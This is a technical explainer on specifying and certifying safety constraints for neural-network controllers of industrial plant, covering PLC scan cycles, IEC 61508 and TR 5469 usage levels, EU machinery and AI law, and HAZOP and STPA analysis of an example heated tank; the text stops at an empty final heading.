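# Specifying and certifying safety constraints on AI controllers of industrial equipment

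## Industrial control and the meaning of certification

Industrial control keeps a physical process, such as filling a tank or firing a furnace, in the condition its operators want by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it. For most of the history of automation, engineers wrote the control rules by hand, and other engineers could read them and object. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. It is usually a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. Such controllers already run real equipment. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced jointly with the chemical company ENEOS Materials that one had been formally adopted at a chemical plant after controlling a distillation column for almost a year. The companies call the adoption a world first.

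Certification is a formal statement by an authorised assessor that a system meets stated requirements. A year of good running is a reason to keep a controller, but an assessor needs a different kind of reason to certify it, because the requirements include limits that the plant must never cross. How far anyone can supply such a reason for a learned controller depends a good deal on where the controller sits in the plant and which systems operate beneath it.

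### The control loop and the PLC

The basic unit of control is the loop. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property and passes the reading to a controller. The controller works out a command from the reading and a set point, the value the operators want, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or switch acts on the process. The sensor then measures again, and the cycle repeats. Loops can be nested, so that one supplies the set point of another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

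The usual computer for this work is the programmable logic controller (PLC), which repeats one fixed routine, the scan cycle, for as long as it runs. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the cycle's steps. The PLC first copies all sensor readings into a reserved part of its memory and keeps that copy unchanged for the rest of the scan. It then runs the program from the first line to the last, reading only from the copy and writing the results to a second reserved area. Next, it sends those results to the actuators. Finally, it handles network traffic, runs diagnostics and resets a watchdog, a timer that signals a fault when a scan fails to finish. The whole cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. An engineer can also set a fixed cycle time. *Execution rules*, a page from a Rockwell Automation manual, describes a controller that waits for this time to run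 out before it starts the next scan.

The fixed copy makes PLC programs predictable, since no reading can change halfway through a calculation. However, the program works from slightly old readings and misses any change that reverses itself between two scans.

Engineers commonly sort a plant's equipment into levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, puts sensors and actuators at level 0, PLCs at level 1, the supervisory computers and operators' screens of a single process at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3 and business networks above that. Predictive machine learning typically appears at levels 0 to 3, and some recent PLCs run small pre-trained models themselves. A learned controller that issues commands is more often placed above the PLC than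 inside it. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which certified PLC programs hold the fast interlocks and learned policies operate on top of those programs. An interlock is a rule, in a controller or in wiring, that blocks a command unless stated conditions are met.

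The separation between the layers adds delay. In one example from D'Agati and colleagues, a planner built on a language model takes about a second to decide to restart a conveyor. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The PLC then receives a well-formed restart command based on an outdated state of the line.

### The example tank

One example is a small heated tank with a learned controller. Liquid enters through an inlet valve and leaves through an outlet, a gauge measures the level, and a heater warms the contents. The controller sets the valve and turns the heater on and off.

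| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cross-section of the tank | 2 m² |
| Height of the tank | 3.00 m |
| Level limit | 2.70 m |
| Largest possible inflow | 0.02 m³/s |
| Fastest possible rise of the level | 1 cm/s |
| Time the inlet valve needs to close | 10 s, at a steady rate |
| Largest rise while the valve closes | 5 cm |
| Gauge error | ±2 cm |
| Control cycle | 1 s |
| Level above which the heater may run | 0.50 m |

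Two of these values follow from others. An inflow of 0.02 m³/s over a surface of 2 m² raises the level by 0.01 m each second, which is the fastest it can rise because no liquid flows back in through the outlet. While the valve closes, the inflow falls evenly from its maximum to zero, so it averages half the maximum and raises the level by 5 cm over the ten seconds. A control cycle of one second is slow for a PLC, but the level moves at most 1 cm in that time, which is acceptable for a tank, though a press or a robot arm would need a shorter cycle.

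The level limit and the heater rule are safety constraints, meaning conditions that the plant's state or a command must meet to prevent a named hazard. The heater rule is also an interlock.

### Hazards, safety functions and the separate safety system

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm to people, property or the environment. The two obvious hazards in the tank are that liquid can spill over the rim and that the heater can overheat if it runs dry. IEC (2022), the international body behind the general standard for such systems, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. By contrast, a vessel strong enough for any pressure its pump can deliver needs no controller to keep it from bursting. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard,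 treats such inherently safe design as the more important method. Functional safety deals with the hazards that such design does not remove.

For each of those hazards, engineers specify a safety function, which brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there when the hazard threatens. A safe state is one in which the hazard no longer threatens. The tank is in a safe state when its inlet valve is shut and its heater is off.

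The specification of a safety function states what must happen and how reliably it must happen. The first part comes from the hazard analysis. In IEC's example, a named valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, so that the vessel does not rupture. The second part comes from the risk assessment, and IEC expresses it as a safety integrity level (SIL). The four levels run from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, and each corresponds to a band of failure rates. This example requires SIL 2. A SIL applies to the whole safety function, from sensor through logic to valve, so the phrase "a SIL 2 neural network" has no clear meaning until someone names the function that the network helps to perform.

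IEC also distinguishes random dangerous failures, which occur as hardware degrades, from systematic ones, which come from causes such as a wrong specification, a software error, or a maintenance mistake. It gives the growing importance of systematic failures as the reason for having SILs. The distinction matters for learned controllers because a trained network, unlike the chip it runs on, does not wear out. Its dangerous errors are therefore systematic, and statistics on ageing components do not help estimate them.

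Safety functions often run in a system separate from the ordinary control system, which keeps the process near its set points. This safety instrumented system consists of sensors, logic and final actuators. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, it trips the plant, that is, forces it into the safe state. According to NIST, such a system is often independent of ordinary control so that a control failure does not impair it. Historically the two were not connected. Some modern products let them exchange data or combine them in one device, though the same safety requirements still apply.

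Keeping the safety system separate from the ordinary controller is very useful when that controller is a learned one. A trip on high level works the same way whether the bad command came from a neural network, a hand-written program or a tired operator, so people can trust the trip without understanding the network. The network's behaviour still matters, because a controller that pushes the level to the threshold every week makes the safety system act every week, and the system could fail each time.

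### Why a good record does not show that a limit holds

Learned control is attractive in plants with many conflicting aims. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a deployment in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's heating network has two units that generate heat and electricity together, a gas boiler and a heat store, and the price of electricity varies. Every 180 seconds, a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by a numerical reward) decided what to run. It acted through the PLC, and the local control of pumps and valves stayed in place beneath it. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer store left its permitted range, 45 to 85 °C during production, the old rule-based control took over until the temperature returned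 to that range.

The reward was a weighted sum of running costs, temperature deviations, switch-ons and a few other terms. A large enough saving elsewhere in the sum can therefore outweigh the penalty for a temperature violation. A heavier penalty makes violations rarer in training but does not rule them out.

In 90 days of simulation, the learned controller outperformed the rule-based one, with costs of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8 and a shortfall from the target temperature of 0.9 K against 1.1 K. In three days on the real network, the learned controller's costs were 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its temperature shortfall was 3.5 K against 1.1 K. The team had calibrated the simulation against the plant to within 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas over two days. Three days at one site, with different starting conditions for each controller, are too few to establish the size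 of the gap, but they show that a good result in simulation may not carry over to the real plant.

The shortfall measure uses a sensor in the upper part of the buffer store and counts only temperatures below the target, but the permitted range applies to the middle of the store and also has an upper limit. A controller could therefore get a perfect score even if the store exceeded 85 °C.

Even a flawless measure, averaged over the plant's operation, cannot show that a limit will always hold, because the average covers only the states the plant visited, while the limit applies to every state it could reach. The tank's controller makes 86,400 decisions a day, or about 2.6 million in a month. All of them could be harmless, with the level averaging a comfortable 1.80 m, and the controller might still open the valve and leave it open at some combination of level, inflow and temperature that did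 not occur that month. The record can also become outdated. CISA lists model drift among the risks, since a model can lose accuracy when the plant produces data unlike its training data, for instance after a change in the production process.

### Verification, validation and two kinds of certificate

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is right. A system can easily pass verification against a wrong specification. Suppose the specification for the tank is "close the inlet valve when the gauge shows 2.70 m". A PLC program can meet this exactly and pass every verification, and the liquid will still go over the limit, because the gauge may read low and the valve takes ten seconds to shut.

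Mistakes of this sort are common. IEC cites a study by HSE, the British safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems. HSE attributed 44% of them, or about fifteen, primarily to the specification, and only 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and is weak evidence about learned controllers, but there is some reason to expect the specification problem to be worse for them. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term semantic gap for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. They expect such gaps to widen as systems take over decisions that used to rest on human intuition. Their main example is automated emergency braking on the open road. A tank is much more predictable than a road, so the concern applies less strongly there.

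Verification can consist of tests, but each test covers only one sequence of inputs. Dantas and colleagues define formal verification as a mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification for all executions. The tool in *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) achieves this by letting each sensor reading take any value of its type at every scan, so a successful proof covers every possible sequence of readings.

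Some proofs cover only a bounded number of scans. For a PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle, a proof over 1,000 scans covers only the first ten seconds. A proof that covers all future scans needs induction, and Dantas and colleagues use a version called *k*-induction. It shows that no violation occurs in the first *k* scans and that any *k* safe scans in a row must be followed by another safe one. In one practical case, PLCverif, a verification tool developed at the physics laboratory CERN, found safety violations in an accelerator's interlock system that manual review had missed.

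A mathematical certificate is a function or set whose checked properties prove that a model of the system stays safe. Rueß and Burton give a compact example for the emergency brake. Let *S* be a set of known safe states and EB the effect of the braking function. The condition to prove is

EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*,

which means that braking from any state in *S* always leads to a state in *S*. If the car starts inside the set and no step leads out of it, then it never leaves, however many steps follow. The set *S* is the certificate. It makes no difference how anyone found it, since the proof rests entirely on checking the condition.

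Despite the similar names, a mathematical certificate is a proof about a model, while certification concerns a real plant in a stated use. An assessor may well accept the certificate as evidence, but someone must then show that the model fits the plant, which further proof within the model cannot do.

Proofs about PLC programs rely on models that can omit a lot. *K-ESBMC* (2026) assumes scans of exactly equal length and leaves out both timing variations within a scan and the continuous physics of the plant. In this model, a timer set to 2.5 seconds on a PLC with a one-second cycle acts after three scans, because it can act only at a scan. More importantly, the provable properties concern the program's inputs and outputs. For the tank, one could prove that the valve command is "close" whenever the reading exceeds some threshold. Proving that the liquid level stays below 2.70 m would also require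 a model of the tank, including its inflow, valve and gauge error. The program may also behave differently on the actual device than in the verifier, a problem that *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) calls the deployment gap.

Any proof about the tank's level therefore depends on every number in the tank's table being correct. If a maintenance crew fits a larger pump, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer describes the actual tank. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. After testing their checks on software controllers and embedded boards, they write that the results "do not certify safety", because the checks establish only that the declared assumptions behind a command still hold when the system releases it. An assessor has to ask for more than that. Rueß and Burton point out that current certification regimes require a correct and complete specification before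 operation begins.

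## Deciding what the AI may control and which rules apply

How much an assessor has to know about a neural network depends on the network's job. If the network alone controls the emergency shutoff of the tank's inlet valve, its mistakes can flood the floor, so someone has to show that they are rare enough. If the network only fills the tank and a separate device shuts the valve in an emergency, most of the network's mistakes only reduce production. This division of work has to be settled before anyone chooses a proof method, and it largely determines which standards and laws apply.

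Engineers can sometimes remove a hazard before deciding what the AI may control. For example, if an overflow pipe just below 2.70 m leads to a catch basin and can carry the full inflow of 0.02 m³/s, the level stays under its limit whatever the controller does. IEC 61508 puts such inherently safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. Engineers need to decide on the AI's role only for the hazards that remain.

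### Three uses of AI

The usual starting point is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that engineers cite by its number, TR 5469. It covers three uses of AI:

- The AI performs the safety function, or part of it. At the tank, a network would judge from sensor data when to shut the inlet valve.
- The AI runs the equipment, and a conventional safety function guards it. A learned controller fills the tank, and a plain level switch shuts the valve if the liquid rises too far.
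- The AI helps engineers to design the safety function. A programming assistant drafts the shut-off logic, which then runs as ordinary code.

A plant's drawings do not always show which of these arrangements it has. One way to find out is to imagine that the AI gives the worst possible command at the worst possible moment. If conventional equipment would still bring the plant to a safe state, the AI is guarded. If safety depends on the AI giving the right command, the AI performs a safety function, even if its makers call it something else.

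TR 5469 is guidance. Nemko, a testing company, points out that a technical report contains no mandatory requirements, so a supplier's claim that a controller is "certified to TR 5469" is not valid.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 refines the three uses into usage levels from A to D. The right-hand column gives examples of these levels for the tank.

| Level | Place of the AI | Example at the tank |
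|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to decide automatically | A network reads a camera image and shuts the inlet valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to decide automatically | A network reports that the level switch may be faulty |
| B1 | Only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the shut-off program |
| B2 | Only in development; the resulting function cannot decide automatically | An AI tool drafts a diagnostic display for the safety system |
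| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | The learned controller fills the tank |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network forecasts energy use on a computer that cannot send commands |

A learned controller guarded by a shut-off belongs at level C, even though it sits outside the safety function, until someone shows that it does not raise the demand rate, meaning how often the safety system has to act. Level D requires enough separation and control of the AI's behaviour that it has no impact on the safety function, and a controller that moves the tank's level up and down all day clearly affects it. ISO/IEC's own example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate. Suppose the shut-off fails once in every 100 demands. If the old controller let the tank reach the shut-off threshold once a year, the tank would exceed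 its limit about once a century. If a learned controller let it reach the threshold every week, the tank would exceed its limit about once every two years, with the same shut-off and no fault in it.

Level A2 can also understate the AI's effect on safety. A diagnostic network makes no decisions, but if operators stop testing the level switch by hand because they expect the network to warn them, the safety function now depends on the network. ISO/IEC therefore adds a note that the evaluation can change with the diagnostic's role.

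The second axis of the scheme is the technology class, which describes how far known methods can show that the AI has the properties a safety system needs. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can supply what is missing. For class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates cases where traditional proof of suitability is possible, conditionally possible or impossible.

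The class depends on the task as well as the algorithm. ISO/IEC consider a transparent and sufficiently complete model likely where a known scientific relationship connects a function's inputs and outputs. For example, the level in the tank can be calculated from inflow, outflow and surface area, so engineers can check a small network's predictions against the formula over the whole range. No such formula exists for distinguishing foam from liquid in a camera image, so a network for that task is much harder to place in class I or II, even if it performs well.

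Class matters most at level A1. At level D, the safety argument depends on the separation, and if that is sound, a class III network is no worse for safety than a class I program. Level C lies in between because someone still has to bound the AI's indirect effect on safety, though a counter on the shut-off can measure the demand rate without anyone having to understand the network.

A model that keeps learning in operation is harder to assess at every level where the AI matters, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. ISO/IEC warn that this undermines the verification. Fixing the weights before testing avoids the problem but requires a procedure for later updates.

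### The case for keeping the AI outside the safety function

A level switch that opens a relay has one input, one threshold and few ways to fail, and assessors have decades of experience with such devices. By contrast, ISO/IEC acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not currently deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. An engineer who puts a neural network in the safety function has to deal with that question even if the function only operates one shut-off valve.

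Anyone who chooses AI may also have to defend that choice after an accident. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Kindermann (2025) expects that people would at present demand to know why he took the risk of using AI. He heads functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a German maker of industrial sensors, and takes part in the standards work himself.

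Conventional safety systems often have two channels, each able to carry out the safety function alone, so that a broken component in one does not disable the other. Klüver and colleagues explain that this protects against random hardware faults but not against systematic ones. Duplicating a network therefore does not protect against its systematic errors, because both copies make the same mistake on the same image.

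Keeping the AI outside the safety functions is easier in process plants than around machines. Klüver and colleagues note that process plants need their safety functions only when the usual controls fail, whereas a machine poses a risk whenever it is in use. The tank can run for months without needing its shut-off, but people who share a workspace with a robot need protection all the time. If a guard stops the robot too readily, operators soon look for a way to bypass it.

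A guard also has to be sufficiently separate from the controller it guards against. IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry, exempts a plant's ordinary control system only if that system is separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. If the same equipment carries out safety and non-safety functions, anything in it that could impair a safety function counts as part of the safety system. A learned controller that shares a processor with the shut-off logic could therefore fall under the full requirements unless the designers show that it cannot interfere with that logic.

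Shared field devices cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. In the tank as described, the learned controller and an emergency shut-off would both use the same inlet valve. If that valve sticks open, the level rises and the shut-off cannot stop the flow. IEC 61511 restricts this kind of sharing, where a single failure both creates the demand and disables the response, unless an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Adding a second valve to the inlet line that the learned controller cannot operate is usually the simpler solution.

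### When the AI has to be inside

A conventional guard needs a measurement that reveals the hazard, such as the level in the tank. For a large vehicle moving through a yard, the hazard is a person in its path, and no simple instrument can tell a person from other objects. Designers can often avoid the problem with a fence, a light curtain, or a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object. But a harvester in tall crops has objects in front of it all day, so it must stop for people without stopping for the maize. If the harvester has no driver, the practical candidate for recognising people is a trained network that works from images. That network performs the safety function at level A1, because a missed person leads directly to harm.

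A simple guard also needs a simple safe state. Klüver and colleagues contrast production machines, which are usually safe once all movement stops, with aircraft in flight and pacemakers, which must keep working. Cutting the power can also be dangerous in some industrial processes. For example, a reactor whose contents generate heat may need its coolant pump to keep running. When the right response depends on the state of the process, the guard needs more logic, but rarely a neural network.

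A guard can also combine a conventional channel with a learned one. Klüver and colleagues suggest that AI could lower the probability of dangerous errors through diversity, meaning that the two channels work on different principles and so seldom share a mistake. The combination's safety depends on how the designers connect the channels. Suppose that a level switch and a neural network processing camera images both monitor the tank. If either can shut the valve alone, the network can cause needless stops but cannot prevent a necessary one, so the safety claim for the level switch holds without any proof about the network. If the valve closes only when both signal for it, there are fewer needless stops, but the network becomes part of the safety function, because its failure to detect the liquid would stop the switch from closing the valve.

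Plant owners will press for that veto, since needless stops are expensive. They should then expect the evidence that level A1 demands.

Kindermann can imagine having to defend himself one day for *not* using AI that would have prevented an accident, and he says some colleagues think that day has already come for simpler applications. This seems plausible for detecting people, where the alternative to an imperfect network may be no detection at all, but not for detecting an overfull tank, which a float and a switch can already do.

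Using AI as a design tool raises fewer difficulties, provided that engineers can check what it produces. If a language model drafts the tank's shut-off program, the result is still PLC code, which a person can read and a verification tool can test against the specification, just as if a colleague had written it. This use fits within an existing standard, IEC 61508. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* describes the scope of the standard's software part, which includes requirements for the tools that developers use, including design, translation and testing tools. The danger is greater when the same AI also writes the tests, because the same misinterpretation of the specification can then appear in both the program and the tests.

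### What the standards contain, and where they stand

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software requirements mention AI only as a technique for correcting faults during operation, and they recommend against that technique from SIL 2 upwards. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the decision. The standard has no general ban on neural networks by name, but they conflict with its more basic assumption that developers derive software step by step from a specification, because a network gets its behaviour from data.

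The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. The final text of Part 2, on hardware and systems, entered formal approval on 29 May 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry. The approval vote on Part 1, the general requirements, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, a British industry group whose members take part in the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the one to certify against.

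The revision brings the technology classes into IEC 61508 itself. Under the 2025 draft of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI published online for comment, the standard applies as it stands to class I algorithms and in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440 to class II algorithms. For class III, the draft mentions only the hardware that runs the algorithm, to which the concept of a SIL can still apply. A supplier could therefore run a class III network on a SIL-rated processor with no accepted route to certifying the network, so a SIL label on such a product may cover only the processor.

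In the summary of the final text, IEC says only that the new edition clarifies its scope, treating "artificial intelligence" as a class of software technology, and refers to external guidance. The new edition is unlikely to explain how to certify a neural network, a task that falls largely to TS 22440.

TS 22440 is to be a technical specification, which, unlike a technical report, can set requirements. A joint group of the international AI and functional safety committees is writing it in three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses of AI as in TR 5469, to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same uses, with specific details on machine learning. Part 3 contains examples of application.

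None of the three parts is ready for use in a contract. The catalogues list them all as projects, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 on 11 April 2026. At that stage, the content may still change considerably. An assessor can use the drafts to see where the requirements are heading, but cannot certify conformity until the specification is final.

Machine controls have their own standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which apply similar ideas. IEC 62061 uses only SIL 1 to SIL 3, on the view that machine hazards do not cause catastrophes. IEC's *Amendment 2* (March 2026) is its latest revision.

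IEC 61508 does not cover a single system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less than SIL 1 performance. Kindermann reports a view among specialists that regulators should be lenient below SIL 1, but he is uneasy about people who feed data into a system and are satisfied when it behaves well. He would at least ask them about requirements, configuration management and proof that the concept is valid. His questions seem fair, because an untested assumption can be wrong even when the risk target is modest.

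### What the law adds

Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding. In the EU, a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard may presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by the consultancy Gofore, notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive. Industry still uses it widely, and assessors such as the German TÜV organisations examine components against it. A certificate under IEC 61508 is therefore good evidence, but it does not replace the legal conformity procedure.

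For machines, that procedure will change on 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive. Klüver and colleagues point out that the regulation expressly counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component. The regulation also lists products for which the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, an assessor that a member state has authorised. The list includes safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

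"Self-evolving" clearly covers a network that keeps learning on the machine. It is less clear whether the term covers a network whose weights the maker froze before delivery, because that network evolved in training but does not evolve in use. A maker who assumes the term excludes frozen networks, and so avoids third-party assessment, takes a considerable legal risk for a small saving.

A guarded learned controller stays off that list if it performs no safety function, but the regulation still applies to it. Under the general requirements for control systems, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying degrees of autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A maker can meet the first requirement only after writing down the defined task.

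The AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain listed EU laws and the product needs third-party assessment. Under a separate provision, AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

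The 2026 amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the listed product laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). How the Act applies to machinery depends on which section of the list machinery law is in. The Act's duties apply directly to products under the laws in one section. For products under the laws in the other, most of the duties take effect only through the product law itself. Suppliers need the amended text to determine which applies, since summaries of the 2024 version may no longer be accurate.

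The supporting European standards are late as well. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes exceptional measures that the European standards bodies adopted in October 2025. The bodies allowed a draft to be published after a positive public enquiry, without the usual formal vote, and asked for small groups of experts to finish the texts. Skipping the vote saves time but removes a stage at which objections could be raised.

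The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is not binding, but it is the closest of these documents to daily plant operation. It asks owners to understand the AI, have a sound reason for using it in the plant, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is largely compatible with using a guarded controller.

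### What operators have allowed learned controllers to do

In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used neural networks to recommend settings for cooling Google's data centres, and human operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and selected the best combination that satisfied safety constraints.

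Several safeguards applied before that choice reached the equipment. The system discarded actions if its predictions about them were too uncertain. The local control system then checked each command against the operators' limits before carrying it out. Operators had deliberately given the AI a narrower range than the equipment could tolerate, and they could switch it off at any time, which returned control to the ordinary rules. Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. The narrower range evidently ruled out some further savings, and the operators accepted that.

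The system was running at several data centres in 2018, but a description that old is weak evidence of what runs there now. DeepMind later tried a related method at two commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports measured savings of about 9% and 13%. The trials were of limited length, so they are better evidence that the method works under supervision than that it would work over years of service.

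Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials gave their learned controller more direct control of a distillation column. Conventional automatic control had not managed the column well, and operators had been setting its valves by hand. The AI took over the valve settings to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. A 35-day test in 2022 came before the long run, and the companies reported about 40% less steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. The AI became a permanent part of the plant in March 2023.

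The companies' announcement concentrates on performance, so it is less helpful to someone who wants to copy the safety arrangements. A successful year does not show which trips acted or how often operators had to step in. An assessor would find that information more useful than the steam saving.

The research factory in Darmstadt followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, keeping its old rule-based control as a backup. In all these cases the learned controller ran the equipment or chose its settings, and no published account reports that it performed the safety function. The cases are therefore evidence for guarded AI and do not support a supplier's argument for a network that detects people.

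### Which rules apply to the tank

The tank's learned controller should be guarded AI, at usage level C. The hazards don't require more than that, because a level switch can detect that the tank is too full or too empty, and the safe state is simple to reach. The tank as described does not yet have such a guard. It needs a high-level switch independent of the gauge, a second inlet valve that the learned controller cannot operate, and a low-level switch that cuts the heater's power directly.

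In a process plant, IEC 61511 then governs these devices, and IEC 61508 governs the development of the components inside them. The network itself needs no SIL. TR 5469 is still useful guidance on the network's indirect effects, mainly its effect on the demand rate, which the plant can measure by counting how often the switches act. Whether the Machinery Regulation applies depends on how the tank is supplied. A tank sold as a complete unit with a motor-driven stirrer is probably a machine, while a fixed vessel in a chemical plant probably is not. The AI Act's high-risk duties are unlikely to apply to the controller as long as it is not a safety component, although a tank in a public water supply would need a closer check.

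The classification can change without any change to the network. Suppose the owner removes the high-level switch after a few needless stops, reasoning that the learned controller has never overfilled the tank. The controller is now the only thing preventing a spill, so it moves from level C to level A1 and needs evidence that nobody collected when it was only filling the tank.

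## Writing safety constraints that can be checked

Choosing a guard for the tank determines which equipment prevents a spill, but engineers must still decide at what level that equipment has to act and what the learned controller may do below that level. To do this, they find the hazards, name the safe state and write, for each hazard, a condition that a person or a program can check. They also record where every variable in the condition comes from.

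### Finding the hazards

The process industry's usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through the plant drawing one pipe or vessel at a time. The designer explains what that part should do, and the chair applies guide words to turn that intention into possible deviations. *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies*, a teaching text, lists the common guide words as No, Less, More, Part Of, As Well As, Reverse and Other Than. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and decides whether the plant needs a change. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people, including operating staff, under an experienced chair from outside the operating company.

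For the tank's inlet pipe, "more flow" prompts the team to consider a stuck valve, a larger pump or a bad command from the controller, all of which end in a spill. "No flow" leads to an empty tank and a dry heater. "Other than" might bring up a delivery of the wrong liquid, which foams and causes a false gauge reading. The guidelines also advise the team to record safeguards that need no further action, so that nobody later removes one through ignorance.

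System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies when a controller's commands would cause hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) has analysts first list the losses that the owner wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive, and identify the situations in which each command would cause a hazard. They must specify the situation because engineers would never have built in a command that was always unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why the plant might fail to carry out a safe one.

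A command can be unsafe in four ways, and turning each unsafe case around gives a constraint:

| How the command is unsafe | Example at the tank | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The controller leaves the inlet valve open as the level nears 2.70 m | It must close the valve as the level nears the limit |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It turns the heater on at 0.30 m | It must not turn the heater on at or below 0.50 m |
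| Too early, too late or out of order | It starts to close the valve at 2.68 m, with up to 5 cm of rise still to come | It must start early enough for the rise to end below 2.70 m |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It leaves the heater on while the level falls past 0.50 m | It must turn the heater off before the level reaches 0.50 m |

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) uses a fixed wording for these constraints: controller X shall, or shall not, provide command Y when a stated condition holds. This makes a missing condition easy to see.

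Even if the four categories are provably complete, as Leveson and Thomas say, the list of situations may not be. An analyst who never thinks of tank cleaning will not find the commands that are unsafe during cleaning. Leveson and Thomas also argue that methods built on their theory can find everything the older methods find, but they developed the method themselves. For a learned controller, it seems sensible to use both STPA and the older methods. An analyst using the older methods would naturally think of a larger pump when considering "more flow". STPA was designed for cases such as a network reopening a valve at the wrong moment while every component is working properly.

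### From a hazard to a number

The safe state has to protect against all the hazards at once. Shutting the tank's inlet valve prevents a spill, but liquid still leaves through the outlet, so the level falls and can expose the heater. The tank's safe state therefore has the inlet valve shut and the heater off.

The 2.70 m limit applies to the actual liquid level, but the controller has only the gauge reading. The gauge may read 2 cm low, the level can rise 1 cm before the next control cycle, and it can rise another 5 cm while the valve closes. These add up to 8 cm, so the condition is that the controller may keep the valve open only while the gauge reads 2.62 m or less.

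The heater rule needs the same treatment, but nobody has stated how fast the outlet can drain the tank. A reading above 0.52 m guarantees a true level above 0.50 m only at the moment of the reading, and the level may fall before the next cycle. Someone has to measure the maximum outflow before this constraint can have a usable threshold.

A record of each variable brings such gaps into the open:

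| Variable | Source | Unit | Error | Greatest permitted age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Gauge | m | ±0.02 | 1 s |
| Inlet valve position | None; the controller has only its own last command | % open | Unknown | Not set |
| Heater surface temperature | None | °C | Unknown | Not set |

A reading's age keeps increasing until a newer reading replaces it. Each further second lowers the threshold by 1 cm, so if a level reading can stay in use for 5 s, the threshold drops from 2.62 m to 2.58 m. The second row covers a common weakness. Leveson and Thomas describe control programs that assume an earlier command worked, which is especially risky where no feedback shows whether it did. The tank's controller cannot tell a valve that has jammed half open from one that has shut.

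### Limits, preconditions and rates

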